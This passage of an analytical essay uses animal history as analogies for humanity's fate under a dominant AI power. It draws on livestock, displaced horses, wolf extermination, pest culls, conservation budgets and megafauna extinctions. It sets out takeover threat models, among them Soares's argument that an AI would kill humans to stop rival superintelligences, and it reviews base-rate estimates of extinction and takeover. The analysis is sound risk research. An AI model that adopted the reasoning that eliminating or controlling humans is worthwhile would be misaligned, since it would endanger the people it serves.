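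Military training ranges matter far more because there are so many of them. Rick Zentelis and David Lindenmayer estimated in 2015 that they cover at least 1% of the world's land, and perhaps 5% or more. Shells and tanks damage the ground, but armies also keep out farming and building. Salisbury Plain in southern England, a training area of about 38,000 hectares, contains the largest remaining stretch of chalk grassland in north-western Europe. At Fort Bragg in North Carolina, fires from artillery practice helped preserve the open pine woods where the red-cockaded woodpecker nests. By 2006 the local population had reached its official recovery target of about 350 breeding groups.

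The woodpecker also benefited from a law that required the army to look after it, so indifference doesn't fully explain its success. Armies also often choose cheap land, which farmers might have left half wild anyway. Even so, the ranges show that heavy use by soldiers can harm many species less than ordinary farming does.

### Why the famous refuges mislead

People write about the DMZ and Chernobyl because wildlife did well there. Nobody makes documentaries about a closed border where soldiers shot all the deer, and few biologists would go there to count animals. Collecting refuges from books and newspapers therefore produces a list of successes, however often closed land fails to protect wildlife.

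The case studies that Gaynor and colleagues reviewed give some idea of how selective that list is. At most 6% of them, or about nine, involved only ways that war helps wildlife. The African parks are even better evidence, because Daskin and Pringle included every population with usable counts, whatever had happened to it. On average, wildlife in the parks declined where there was war.

Another problem is that these areas are small. The Korean strip is about 0.0006% of the world's land, and adding the whole Chernobyl zone brings the total to about 0.004%. Training ranges cover more than a thousand times as much land as the strip, but most of them exist because of peacetime budgets. They survive as habitat because a stable government can afford to keep the land and feed its soldiers.

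Food may explain much of the difference between Korea and Angola or Mozambique. The people around the African parks were hungry, and armed men could hunt wherever there was game. In Korea the front has barely moved for 70 years, and minefields keep hunters out. When a war drives farmers away but leaves armed men to live off the land, the animals disappear, as they did in Gorongosa, where the herds recovered after the war ended. In Colombia, by contrast, war had held back forest clearing, and cattle moved in after the peace.

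## Useful animals, pests and predators

People are indifferent to ants, but they breed some animals and poison others, and their treatment of a single species can change completely within a century. Humans living beside an AI power could end up in the position of any of these animals.

### Livestock

The animals people find most useful have become far more numerous. According to the United Nations' Food and Agriculture Organization, the number of living chickens rose from about 4 billion in 1961 to more than 26 billion in 2022. Over the same period, pigs rose from about 400 million to nearly a billion, and cattle from about 940 million to about 1.5 billion. Livestock now weigh far more in total than all wild mammals.

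These numbers are a poor guide to how the animals live. Farming can cut chickens' lives short without any hostility toward them. A chicken can live for five years or more, but farmers usually slaughter meat chickens at about six weeks. Hatcheries kill most male chicks of egg-laying breeds on the day they hatch, because the chicks will never lay eggs and grow too slowly to cover the cost of their feed.

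Usefulness protected only the kind of animal that owners wanted. People bred cattle from the aurochs, a wild ox, but farms took over its land, hunters reduced its numbers, and the last known one died in Poland in 1627. An AI power that found a use for humans might likewise keep many of them and breed or train them for that use, which would not help people who wanted to live on their own terms.

In his essay on why an indifferent AI would kill everyone, Nate Soares says people keep cows mainly because they don't yet know how to turn the same matter into something more useful. If laboratories learn to grow meat cheaply, he thinks the number of cows might "fall off a cliff". A commenter objected that people already take cows apart for their parts. But farmers now breed a new calf for each cow they slaughter, and Soares is describing a world where they would have no reason to replace them.

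### Horses after the engine

Working horses are the best-documented case of a useful animal whose owners found something better. Their number in England peaked at 3.25 million in 1901, according to the economic historian Gregory Clark's *A Farewell to Alms* (2007). Railways had taken over long-distance haulage decades earlier, but horses still ploughed fields and pulled wagons over short distances, and the railways probably gave them more to carry. After the petrol engine arrived, their number fell to under two million by 1924. Clark points out that the horses could always have kept their jobs at some wage, but it was too low to pay for their feed.

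American farms had about 26 million horses and mules around 1915 and about 3 million in 1960. Nobody had set out to get rid of horses, but owners bred fewer foals and sold many of the surplus animals for slaughter, some for pet food.

The number of horses in the United States later recovered somewhat. The American Horse Council, an industry group, estimated that the country had 7.2 million in 2017, but the 1960 count covered only farms, so comparing the two exaggerates the recovery. Only about half a million of the horses in 2017 were working animals. Most of the others were for riding, shows and racing, so they exist because people enjoy having or watching them. In poorer countries many horses still pull carts and ploughs, because a tractor costs more than a horse.

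### How people exterminated wolves

Farmers and governments killed wolves because wolves eat livestock and occasionally attack people. In 1653 the English authorities in Ireland offered £6 for a female wolf, £5 for a male and ten shillings for a suckling cub. The bounty for females may have been higher because killing them also prevented future litters. Wolves died out in Ireland, Britain and Japan, and they have lost about 30% of their original range worldwide, according to *Long-term dynamics and distribution of large carnivores in Poland*. In parts of Europe the loss of wild prey also contributed. By the 1970s Italy had only about 100 wolves. *Physiological Responses and Safety Evaluation of Combined Fremont™ Snare and Medetomidine–Ketamine–Acepromazine Immobilization*, a study of Italian wolves, attributes this to a deliberate and sustained effort to remove a perceived threat.

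The United States had at least 250,000 wolves before European settlers arrived. Trapping and poisoning had eliminated them from the Rocky Mountains by the 1930s, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Idaho officials say state's wolf population dropped by about 100 wolves*. KLCC's *Trump's removal of wolf protections would change little in the Pacific Northwest* (2026) reports that wolves disappeared from the Pacific Northwest in the 1950s, after a campaign led by ranchers. By the 1960s only a few hundred were left in the 48 contiguous states, nearly all in northern Minnesota.

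Hatred played some part in the killing of wolves. In *Vicious* (2004), the historian Jon Coleman describes American settlers who tortured wolves they had already caught, which did nothing to protect their livestock. But ranchers had enough reason to kill wolves without hating them, because wolves preyed on their animals.

### Recovery, and its limits

In the 1970s the United States and several European countries began to protect wolves by law. The American government released Canadian wolves in Idaho and Yellowstone in 1995 and 1996, and the Wolf Conservation Center now puts the number of grey wolves in the contiguous states at about 7,600. Europe had more than 21,500 wolves by 2022, 58% more than a decade earlier, according to *Continuing recovery of wolves in Europe* (Di Bernardi, Chapron and colleagues, 2025). In Germany the known number rose from 268 to 1,633 between the 2014/15 and 2024/25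 counts.

The law was one of several causes of the wolves' recovery. After the Second World War many Europeans left their hill farms, and the wolves' wild prey recovered. Fewer people therefore had a reason to kill wolves when killing them became illegal.

Some governments are now undoing part of that protection. In June 2025 the European Union moved wolves from "strictly protected" to "protected", which lets member states allow regulated hunting as long as the population stays healthy. Parliament approved the change by 371 votes to 162 (European Parliament, *Habitats Directive*). A WWF director told Euronews (2024) that the change was politically motivated, while its supporters in Parliament said wolf numbers had recovered. Wolves kill about 0.065% of the EU's 60 million sheep a year, or roughly 39,000, but the losses fall on a small number of shepherds, so the low average can hide serious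 harm to some of them.

Idaho is deliberately reducing its wolf population to about 500. The state estimates that it had 1,129 wolves in 2025, down from more than 1,650 in 2020, although it changed its counting method in between. Sweden will let hunters kill 72 of its roughly 355 wolves in 2027, even though the population is inbred. The Swedish Society for Nature Conservation calls the decision outrageous, and a court blocked a smaller cull the year before. The Dutch government plans to let provinces create wolf-free zones, according to IamExpat's *The Netherlands plans to allow wolf culling and wolf-free zones* (2026).

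Wolves in these places are in no immediate danger of extinction, but they don't control their own numbers. Bostrom described gorillas as being in the same position, and humans could plausibly end up there too under an AI power that cared slightly about them and found them a nuisance.

### Killing pests without hating them

The United States publishes unusually detailed figures on the animals its government kills as pests. Wildlife Services, a programme of the Animal and Plant Health Inspection Service (APHIS), answers calls from farmers, airports and others who have trouble with animals. In the 2025 fiscal year it killed about 2.83 million animals and drove off 25.2 million unharmed, according to APHIS. Invasive species made up 86.7% of those killed.

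The other 375,616 were native animals. The Center for Biological Diversity's *“Cyanide Bombs” Killed Dramatically Less Wildlife in 2025, Data Shows* (2026) lists 61,266 coyotes, 23,421 beavers and 324 grey wolves among them. It also counts at least 2,458 animals that agents killed by mistake, including 518 river otters. The Center campaigns against the programme but uses the government's data.

At Denver's airport, the programme's agents killed 6,341 wild animals in 2025, according to KUNC's *DIA air traffic is hitting more wildlife than usual* (2026). They killed pigeons, blackbirds and doves most often. The staff have no hostility towards rabbits, but rabbits can damage aircraft. In April 2025 a jet engine sucked in a jackrabbit on take-off, causing $344,500 in damage. Agents remove an average of 581 rabbits and 102 coyotes from the airfield each year, and many of them get in by digging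 under the fence. The agents have recommended adding a skirt to the bottom of the fence to keep more of them out.

This kind of killing requires only a conflict of interest, such as wolves eating lambs that a shepherd needs to sell. Under the rule of gain, cost and weight, relief from a threat is a gain, so a shepherd who gives wolves no weight will shoot one whenever the lambs it would probably take are worth more than the bullet and his time. If he cares slightly about wolves, he might tolerate losing a lamb or two first.

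A poisoned carcass kills any wolf that eats from it, so someone who poisons wolves to protect lambs doesn't need to know which wolves kill them. In Washington State, only five of the 49 wolf packs were involved in any known attack on livestock in 2025, according to Gorge News Center's *Washington's wolf population increases 17% in 2025* (2026). The share was probably higher a century ago, when hunters had killed most of the wild prey. Sorting the dangerous animals from the harmless ones takes work, and someone who doesn't care about the harmless ones has no reason to do it. In Montana, Wildlife Services killed about 11,000 wild animals over three years in places with no recorded damage, according to an NPR investigation broadcast by the public radio network APR (2024).

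### Why people don't trade with ants

If usefulness protects animals, it matters whether humans would be useful to an AI power. People who doubt it often say that humans don't trade with ants, because ants have nothing people want and people could take it if they did. Katja Grace (2023) replies that trade is mostly about services, which are hard to take by force. She argues that ants could clean the insides of pipes, drive other insects off crops, carry glue into cracks and look for leaks inside walls.

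Grace also estimates what it would cost to pay ants to clean a floor. An ant eats about two milligrams a day, so a colony of a million needs two kilograms of food a day, or about $3 worth of sugar. She raises the wage to $5 because the ants would have to give up foraging. A colony of meat ants can strip a small carcass at about 70 grams a day, and she guesses that a small cafeteria drops about 50 grams of crumbs. The ants could therefore clean the floor for $5 a day, while a human cleaner costs around $35 an hour. These are rough guesses, and nobody knows whether ants would agree to work for food.

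Grace thinks people don't hire ants because the two can't communicate. People can't explain the job or promise sugar in return, and an ant may not remember a bargain it made five minutes earlier. Even a very simple message would benefit both sides, such as telling the ants in a kitchen that they will get a plate of honey in the garden if they leave and be killed if they stay.

AI systems can already talk with people, so no language barrier would separate them from humans. Grace argues that even if a superintelligence had thoughts no human could follow, trade would not require them, because anyone can understand an offer like "Go over there and we won't kill you." She accepts that AI will probably do everything better than humans eventually, but this may happen well after AI becomes very powerful.

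The pest figures give her some support. Wildlife Services drove off almost nine animals for each one it killed. Loud noises and rows of flags on fences are crude ways to tell an animal to go elsewhere, and when they work, people often don't bother to kill it. The ratio probably overstates this, since a flock that returns every morning may be counted many times, and some of the restraint comes from law and public opinion.

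### Whether usefulness would last

Soares, writing partly in answer to Grace, argues that an AI stops trading with you once it can rearrange your atoms into "an even better trading partner", and he doubts that humans are the best possible partners for anything. His example is the horse, whose numbers collapsed when cars arrived. He says the remaining horses survive because some people care about them.

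The history of working horses supports his main point. Unlike ants, horses could understand simple orders and did work that people valued, but they were still replaced. The history also supports Grace's point about timing. England had more working horses in 1901 than ever before, a century after steam engines had spread through its industry, because engines could not yet do everything that horses did. People might also have plenty of work for some time after AI becomes very powerful, although that period could be short if AI improves quickly.

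Working horses lived on feed from their owners and were born only because their owners bred them. Humans grow their own food and have children without anyone's permission. If an AI power no longer needed human workers and stopped paying them, they would not starve as long as they still had their farmland. The AI power would have one less reason to spare them, but it would not do them much harm unless it wanted their land or feared them. The comparison with horses would be closer for people who had already come to depend on AI-run farms and power stations.

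### Whether humans would be a threat

Soares also replies that humans could build a rival superintelligence. He thinks it would be easier for the first AI to kill everyone than to protect all its machinery from whatever people built next.

The wolf record shows that people will kill nearly every member of a species over a threat much smaller than this. People have also killed animals for what their offspring might do, as under the Irish bounties. Swissinfo's *Permits for wolf culling rise sharply in Switzerland* (2026) reports that Swiss authorities had approved preventive culls for 39 wolf packs by the start of autumn 2026, up from 22 a year earlier, and that they can now issue a permit before anyone has confirmed that a pack has pups.

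Two differences between humans and wolves might help humans. A wolf always has its teeth, but people need computer chips, data centres and a great deal of electricity to build a superintelligence, so an AI power could seize or guard those and leave the people alone. People can also agree to terms, as Grace points out. A government, unlike a wolf, could promise to build no more AI and let inspectors check. But among billions of people, somebody might secretly break the promise, and the AI power might not want to take that risk.

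Whether it chose inspection would depend partly on cost, and the German figures support Soares's argument. Germany spent more than €17 million in 2025 to help farmers protect their herds from wolves, according to Világgazdaság's *Ötszörösére nőtt a farkastámadások száma Németországban* (2026). That is more than €10,000 for each known wolf, and over twenty times what the country paid to compensate for the animals wolves attacked. Shooting the wolves would have been much cheaper, but Germans pay for this protection because many of them want the wolves to live.

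## What people spend to keep wildlife alive

Germany's spending on wolves is a small part of what governments, charities and companies around the world pay to keep wild animals alive. Several organisations have tried to estimate the total. Their estimates are a rough measure of how much a powerful species values the survival of weaker ones.

### The yearly budget

The most detailed recent estimate is the United Nations Environment Programme's *State of Finance for Nature 2026*. It covers spending on "nature-based solutions", meaning work that protects, restores or sustainably manages ecosystems and also benefits people. This spending came to $220 billion in 2023, about 90% of it from governments. The largest item was $82.2 billion of domestic government spending on biodiversity and landscape protection, up 11% in a year. Another $66.3 billion went to sustainable farming, forestry and fishing,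 and about $30 billion to wastewater and pollution.

The research firm BloombergNEF reached a similar total of $208 billion a year in *Gap Between Current Biodiversity Finance and Future Funding Needs Widens* (2024). The table converts these sums into shares of world output, which was about $114 trillion by UNEP's figures.

| Yearly flow | US$ billion | Share of world output |
|---|---|---|
| Domestic government spending on biodiversity and landscapes (UNEP) | 82 | 0.07% |
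| All money for biodiversity (BloombergNEF) | 208 | 0.18% |
| All nature-based solutions (UNEP) | 220 | 0.19% |
| Government subsidies that harm nature (UNEP) | 2,400 | 2.1% |
| All public and private finance that harms nature (UNEP) | 7,300 | 6.4% |

Even the smallest share is hundreds of millions of times the trillionth of human resources that Paul Christiano mentioned in his reply to Soares. But not all the money reflects concern for animals, since a marsh that cleans a town's sewage is useful to the town whatever lives in it. UNEP also applied the same percentages to each country's budget categories, so its total is approximate.

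Common Dreams' *Global Summit Ends Without Securing Finance Commitments Needed to Protect Biodiversity* (2026) quotes the journalist John Cannon as writing that spending is still far short of the $200 billion a year that governments have agreed to reach by 2030. Both totals above already exceed that amount. Cannon is right only if spending on things like sustainable farming and sewage is excluded, though that narrower definition is probably closer to what most people mean by saving wildlife.

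### The shortfall

BloombergNEF estimates that restoring and maintaining biodiversity would cost $1.15 trillion in 2030, with a funding gap of $942 billion. The Paulson Institute (2025), an American think tank, gives the same gap, so the two sources are probably reporting one estimate.

The institute's earlier estimate of the gap, for 2020, was $711 billion. Altiorem's *Financing nature*, a summary of the report behind that estimate, gives world spending as $124–143 billion a year and the amount needed as $722–967 billion. The gap could therefore have been anywhere from about $600 billion to $820 billion, and $711 billion is the midpoint. UNEP's target of $571 billion a year by 2030 is much lower because it covers only nature-based solutions.

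In October 2026 governments met in Yerevan, Armenia, to review the biodiversity targets they had set in 2022. They found the world off track on almost all of them, according to The Straits Times' *Countries reach COP17 deal to speed up biodiversity action* (2026). Governments, charities and investors announced just over $1.8 billion in new money during the conference, about 0.2% of the funding gap BloombergNEF estimated. A separate fund is supposed to raise at least $1 billion a year from companies that profit from genetic data. By the end of the conference it had $10,000 in pledges, according to a WWF statement quoted by Common Dreams.

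For comparison, UNEP estimates that $7.3 trillion a year finances activities that could damage nature, though the figure doesn't measure actual destruction. About $4.9 trillion is private loans, bonds and shares in sectors such as utilities, industry and energy. The other $2.4 trillion is government subsidies, nearly half of them for fossil fuels. Governments subsidise fuel because voters like it cheap, and hardly consider the effect on wildlife.

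Townshend (2025), in *Financing Nature*, a presentation for the Paulson Institute, claims that governments spend more in a month on subsidies that harm nature than in a year on conservation. UNEP's figures support this, with subsidies of $200 billion a month and public spending on nature-based solutions of $197 billion for all of 2023. Townshend's own, narrower subsidy figure does not, because it is $840 billion a year, or $70 billion a month, which is less than the $82 billion a year UNEP gives for biodiversity alone.

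### Where the protected land is

These budgets leave out the crops and timber that people give up when they protect land. In August 2026 protected areas covered 17.36% of the world's land and inland waters and 9.81% of the sea, according to Protected Planet's *Discover the world’s protected and conserved areas*, a database that governments report to. Counting other conserved areas raises the shares to 18.45% and 10.03%. Governments have promised to reach 30% on both land and sea by 2030.

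In 2009 Lucas Joppa and Alexander Pfaff examined which land 147 countries had protected. In most of them, protected areas were higher, steeper, and further from roads and cities than the rest of the country. They also tended to be on land less suitable for farming. Within countries, this pattern was strongest in the most strictly protected areas.

Reserves are often on remote, steep land that might have stayed wild without protection, so comparing them with average land makes them look more effective than they are. In 2011 Joppa and Pfaff compared protected land with unprotected land of similar height, slope and remoteness. Protection still reduced clearing in about three-quarters of the countries studied, but in about 80% of the countries studied, this comparison cut the estimated benefit by half or more.

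Countries don't seem to have chosen sites much better since. Oscar Venter and colleagues reported in 2018 that, for both older protected areas and those created between 2004 and 2014, countries avoided good farmland and did not target places with many threatened vertebrates. The newer areas gave 85 more threatened vertebrate species adequate protection. Venter's team calculated that the same spending could have done this for more than 2,500 if the areas had been placed to cover as many of these species as possible.

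Many real protected areas are therefore more like the invented bog, which even an indifferent power left alone, than the hillside, which was spared by a power that cared slightly. Protecting such land can still be worthwhile, because the law may prevent farming there if it becomes profitable. But the share of land under protection overstates how much people have given up for wildlife.

Governments passed 10% protection of the ocean in April 2026, six years after the deadline they had set, according to IUCN's *World reaches milestone for nature* (2026). They had added about 5 million square kilometres in two years, mostly in national waters. Only 1.66% of the high seas is protected. These waters are remote, but no single government can close them to fishing, and a treaty that lets countries do so together came into force only in January 2026.

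A protected area may also get little protection in practice. IUCN says that many marine protected areas have no active management. On land, Jonas Geldmann and colleagues compared 12,315 protected areas with similar unprotected land in 2019. On average, human pressure, such as farming and building, had grown at least as fast inside the protected areas over 15 years.

### What the money achieves

Conservation works better when people act on a particular threat. A 2024 meta-analysis in *Science* by Penny Langhammer and colleagues combined 186 studies containing 665 trials, some of them more than a century old. Each trial measured wildlife or habitat over time and compared places where people had acted with similar places where they had not, or with an earlier period before they acted. A population that fell by 10% would therefore count as a success if a similar population without help fell by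 half.

Conservation improved the state of wildlife or habitat in 45% of the trials and slowed its decline in another 21%. In the remaining trials, it made no difference or the outcome was worse than without it. Removing invasive species and reducing habitat loss were among the most effective measures. The true success rate may be lower, since researchers are less likely to publish failures and probably study well-run projects more often than neglected ones. The trials are still much better evidence than a list of famous rescues because they compare conservation with doing nothing.

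The California condor, a vulture with a wingspan of nearly three metres, is one of those rescues. Only 22 were left in 1982. Biologists caught the last wild one in 1987 and bred the birds in zoos. A pair normally raises one chick every two years but will lay again if keepers take the egg away, so the zoos could produce chicks faster than wild pairs did. At the end of 2022 there were 561 condors, 347 of them in the wild. The programme is often said to cost about $5 million a year, or roughly $9,000 for each living bird, close to what Germany spends per wolf.

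Condors feed on carcasses that hunters have shot and swallow fragments of lead bullets. Lead poisoning causes about half of the wild condor deaths whose cause is known. This is by-product harm, and California responded by banning lead ammunition for hunting from 2019. Copper bullets cost only a little more, so the alternative was cheap, like the filter for the invented smelter.

Similar measures helped green sea turtles, which the IUCN moved from "endangered" to "least concern" in 2025. People protected nesting beaches, dimmed coastal lights and got fishing fleets to use gear that lets turtles escape, according to Scripps News' *Wildlife populations have shrunk 73% since 1970* (2026). The work took 50 years and spanned some 80 countries. The number of wild tigers also rose from about 3,200 in 2010 to about 5,700 in 2025, though part of the increase comes from better counting.

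### Which animals get help

Condors, turtles and tigers are all large, popular animals. In 2025 Benoit Guénard and colleagues analysed about 14,600 conservation projects that received nearly $2 billion over 25 years. About 83% of the money went to vertebrates, while plants and invertebrates each received less than 7%. Large mammals received more than 80% of the money for mammals, although they make up about a third of threatened mammal species. Nearly 30% of all the money went to species that are not in danger.

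Only about 6% of threatened species received any of this money. In 2024, Rebecca Senior and colleagues used a looser test: whether threatened land species had suitable protection against their main threats, such as a reserve covering enough of their habitat or controls on trade. They found that protection was missing or clearly inadequate for 58% of the species. Both studies could have missed local work that never reached a database. Even so, there is no sign of a project aimed specifically at saving most threatened species.

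Conservation also mostly protects populations, which can mean killing individuals. In 2024 the US Fish and Wildlife Service approved a plan to shoot up to about 450,000 barred owls over 30 years because they are driving out the rarer northern spotted owl. Bluefin tuna count as a success because the Atlantic and Pacific stocks are no longer overfished, but boats still catch thousands of tonnes of them, and people who want the species to survive may not care at all whether any particular fish lives.

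### When money runs short

People often do less to protect wildlife when they have urgent problems of their own. Wars have stopped ranger patrols across Africa, but a fall in tourism can do the same. During the Covid-19 pandemic, visitors stopped coming and more than half of Africa's protected areas reported cutting or halting patrols. Over a quarter of rangers surveyed in more than 60 countries said their pay had been cut or delayed.

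Protected areas in poorer countries also depend on a few foreign donors. Sharon Atieno reports that international support for them grew from $396 million in 2014 to more than $1.1 billion in 2024. But five donors, including Germany, the World Bank and the United States, have provided 54% of that support since 2022, according to Campaign for Nature's *International Funding for “30x30” Biodiversity Target Remains Billions Short of Global Goals*. In 2025 the United States dismantled its aid agency, USAID, which had paid for conservation projects in dozens of countries. UNEP expects aid cuts to reduce funding for nature.

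UNEP estimates that public spending on nature-based solutions in Africa fell by 76% between 2022 and 2023. Such a sudden drop may partly reflect poor data, but a decline is plausible because a government in financial trouble has to pay soldiers and teachers first.

### Rescued species and shrinking populations

In 2020 Friederike Bolam and colleagues estimated that conservation had prevented between 28 and 48 extinctions of bird and mammal species since 1993. They gave experts the population size, trends and threats for each of the most endangered species and asked how likely it was to have died out without help. In the same period 15 species did die out or probably did, so without conservation there would have been about three to four times as many extinctions. The estimate can't be checked directly, but the condor would almost certainly have died out without conservation.

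The Living Planet Index, which the Zoological Society of London produces with WWF, tracks 35,803 populations of 5,790 vertebrate species. These populations shrank by 73% on average between 1970 and 2022, or about 2.5% a year, with no sign yet of a recovery. The average decline was 85% in fresh water, 69% on land and 59% at sea, according to Daily Sabah's *Global wildlife populations decline 73% over 5 decades* (2026).

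The 73% figure is an average of proportional changes across populations, not the share of wild animals that have disappeared, so a small population counts as much as a large one. If one population fell from 100 animals to 10 while another stayed at 10,000, this kind of average would show a 68% decline, although fewer than 1% of the animals had gone. About half of the populations in the index are stable or growing. Brian Leung and colleagues showed in 2020 that fewer than 3% of the populations accounted for the whole decline in an earlier edition, and that the trend became a slight increase without them. The average therefore overstates how widespread the losses are, but some populations have collapsed.

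A species can survive with a few hundred animals, and a zoo, a fenced valley or a ban on one kind of bullet may be enough to keep them alive. People have saved dozens of species this way while spending about 0.2% of world output or less on nature. Keeping wildlife abundant takes large areas of good land and water, which people also want for food and have rarely given up out of slight concern for wildlife.

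## How often a more capable species has wiped out others

People probably wiped out many of the largest land animals before anyone kept records, though modern conservation has since kept dozens of species from dying out. Those early losses can serve as a base rate, which is how often something has happened in similar cases. Forecasters often start from a base rate and then adjust it for whatever is unusual about the new case. For AI, the similar cases would be the times when a much more capable species appeared among others.

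### The loss of the large animals

Between about 50,000 and 3,000 years ago, half the species and two-thirds of the genera of mammals heavier than 44 kilograms died out, according to Barnosky's *Megafauna Biomass Tradeoff as a Driver of Quaternary and Future Extinctions* (2008). Biologists call animals this large megafauna. More than 178 species disappeared, including mammoths, giant ground sloths and sabre-toothed cats, and about 183 survived.

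The losses differed greatly between continents. The table counts genera that vanished from a continent, even if they survived elsewhere.

| Continent | Large-mammal genera lost | Earlier human species present |
|---|---|---|
| Australia | 88% | no |
| South America | 83% | no |
| North America | 72% | no |
| Eurasia | 35% | yes |
| Africa | 21% | yes |

Extinctions were worst where modern humans were the first humans the animals had met. African animals had lived beside humans and their ancestors for longer than animals anywhere else, and may have slowly adapted to them. On nearly every island that people reached, extinctions soon followed, especially of birds.

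### Hunting or climate

The climate was also changing quickly during this period, and scientists have argued for decades about how much it contributed to the extinctions. If it contributed a lot, half is too high a base rate for how often a more capable species wipes out others.

Barnosky blames both humans and climate for the extinctions. Human numbers began to rise steeply between 15,500 and 11,500 years ago, and during that time a sudden cold spell reduced plant growth in the Americas and northern Eurasia. In Alaska and the Yukon, the first losses came when hardly anyone lived there, so hunters are unlikely to have caused them.

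The evidence that people caused the extinctions has become stronger since he wrote. Svenning, Lemoine and colleagues (2024), in *The late-Quaternary megafauna extinctions*, point out that earlier ice ages were about as severe as the last one but did not hit large animals harder than small ones. Relatives of the elephant lived in North America for 16 million years, through many changes in climate, and disappeared only about 10,000 years ago. In lake sediments there, spores of fungi that grow on dung became scarce roughly 14,000 to 13,000 years ago, before the cold spell began, which suggests that the big plant-eaters were already in decline.

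The DNA of surviving species fits this account. Differences between the two copies of an animal's genome reflect how large its population was in the past. *Worldwide Late Pleistocene and Early Holocene population declines in extant megafauna* uses these differences to study 139 large species and finds that 91% declined, and that the largest species declined most steeply. The timing of these declines matches the spread of modern humans better than it matches changes in climate.

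Much of this work comes from one group at Aarhus University, so the studies are less independent than they look. Jens-Christian Svenning also worked on *Global late Quaternary megafauna extinctions linked to humans, not climate change* (Sandom, Faurby and colleagues, 2014), which compared losses country by country. Other researchers are more cautious. *Expanding the Zooarchaeology by Mass Spectrometry reference library for North American mammals*, published in October 2026, calls the causes of the North American losses "fiercely debated". *Warming, thresholds and extinctions*, a review from August 2026, reports that scientists have few direct dates for when species died out.

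Recent evidence on mammoth hunting is mixed. *Un studiu de reper arată că mamuții lânoși au dispărut* (Jucan, 2026), a Romanian news report, describes a study which found that people hunted mainly female woolly mammoths, which would have cut births far more than killing males. But Múlt-kor's *Mégsem a túlvadászat okozhatta a mamutok kipusztulását* (2026) reports that some stone tools found beside mammoth bones in North America may have belonged to people who scavenged carcasses.

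The evidence is thinnest in Australia, where archaeologists have found no kill sites. A cut in the shin bone of an extinct kangaroo was one possible sign of butchery, but in 2025 *Australia’s First Peoples* concluded that someone had probably cut the bone after it had dried out or fossilized, perhaps while collecting fossils. *Collagen fingerprinting and sequence analysis provides a molecular phylogeny* puts the arrival of humans as early as 65,000 years ago and the loss of nearly 90% of the large species by about 46,000 years ago. People and giant kangaroos may therefore have shared the continent for almost 20,000 years.

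Such a long overlap rules out a quick slaughter but not a slow one. If hunters killed slightly more animals than were born, so that the population shrank by 1% a year, it would be only a tenth smaller after ten years, which a hunter would hardly notice. But a population of 10,000 would be down to its last animal in about 900 years. Svenning told Nautilus that nobody at the time had an overview of what was happening. People were probably the main cause of the extinctions worldwide, without intending to exterminate anything, though climate may have made matters worse in some regions.

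### A prior for AI

In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, the economist Zach Freitas-Groff (2023) used these losses, among other cases, to estimate the risk from superhuman AI. He calls the result a prior, meaning a starting estimate to revise in light of other evidence. It dates from May 2023, so it doesn't account for what AI systems have done since. It also isn't the same kind of estimate as Evan Hubinger's, which is more than 10% within a decade.

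Forecasters call a set of comparable cases a reference class. Freitas-Groff uses six: the arrival of much more capable species, known threats such as asteroids, the power of governments and companies, past inventions, existing AI systems, and faulty products. He gives the species the most weight. For each kind of newcomer he estimates the share of other species that died out because of it. Over the first fifty years, his figures run from 0 to 67%, with a weighted arithmetic mean of 6.7% and a weighted geometric mean of 0.5%. (A later passage of the same document gives 8.2% and 0.9%, apparently for the same calculation.)

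The two means differ so much because a few high values dominate an arithmetic mean, while a geometric mean gives tiny values much more influence. For example, the arithmetic mean of 50% and 0.1% is about 25%, but their geometric mean is about 3% if one averages the odds, as he does.

Combining the reference classes gives a prior for human extinction from AI by 2070 of between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 6, with averages from about 0.03% to 4%. Asteroids, exploding stars and other known threats lower the estimate because each has at most a 0.06% chance of causing extinction over fifty years. The reference class of past inventions gives about 4%, but no invention has caused human extinction, so that figure depends mostly on the initial statistical assumption.

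He also estimated that AI would come to control between 5% and 60% of humanity's resources, with averages of 16% to 26%. By these estimates, humans are much more likely to end up in the position of Bostrom's gorillas than to die out.

### Dividing by the number of apes

Humans are one of eight living great ape species, and the other seven have not driven any species to extinction, as far as anyone knows. Freitas-Groff therefore divides the human record by eight to get the average for a great ape, which reduces the loss of 50% of large species to 6.25%. Dividing by the roughly 450 primate species gives 0.11%. He includes both the divided and undivided figures in the same average.

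He got ten of the 17 figures in his table of eventual losses by dividing in this way. The simple averages below give every figure equal weight.

| Figures included | Average share of species lost |
|---|---|
| All 17 | 12% |
| Without the ten divided figures | 24% |
| Also without the three for invasive mammals | 42% |

His own weighted average for the 17 is 11%, so equal weights change little. Leaving out the division doubles the result.

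An argument by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, which Freitas-Groff quotes, supports dividing. Carlsmith answers the usual comparison with apes by pointing out that chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but have never controlled what happens to them, so a lead in intelligence doesn't always bring control. *A response to the Richards et al.'s The Illusion of AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues similarly that humans could not have pushed rhinos towards extinction if humans had been only a few times more intelligent than rhinos. Nobody has a scale on which "a few times" means anything definite, but it is plausible that control requires a large enough gap.

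By Barnosky's account, earlier human species hunted big game well and lived among Eurasia's large animals for at least 400,000 years without causing significant extinctions. So being a clever hunter with weapons was not enough to wipe out other species. Svenning and colleagues suspect that earlier humans did cause some losses, and they think modern humans caused more because they were more numerous and had a more advanced culture.

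The division mixes the question of how likely a clever newcomer is to become dominant with the question of how many species die out once it has. Dividing by eight in effect puts the chance of dominance at one in eight, which is an odd way to estimate it for AI because, unlike chimpanzees, AI systems already have language and can use human technology. Someone who thinks AI has a 40% chance of becoming dominant would multiply 50% by 0.4 and get 20%. If an AI power is already dominant, there's no reason to divide.

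Neanderthals may be a closer parallel to humans than mammoths are, because they competed with modern humans for the same food and shelter. Freitas-Groff considered extinct human species but left them out because it is too unclear why they disappeared. By his rough count, modern humans may have finished off one of about 18. Some of the others interbred with modern humans and partly merged into their population, which is hard to classify as either survival or extinction.

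### Speed and invasive species

The large animals died out over tens of thousands of years, so Freitas-Groff had to decide how much of that to expect from AI within ten or fifty years. If AI changes the world only as fast as a biological species does, the figures for humans drop to about zero in both periods. He also tries measuring time in computation, estimating how many calculations human brains had performed by the time of the extinctions and how soon AI could perform as many. On that measure, he gives the whole effect about a one in four chance of arriving within ten years and treats it as certain within fifty. His estimates blend the two approaches.

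The fifty-year figures come from counting calculations, but extinction depends on more than thinking. An AI power would also have to build mines, factories and power stations, which takes time however fast it thinks. But a factory can turn out machines much faster than ice-age parents could raise hunters, so the figures could be wrong in either direction.

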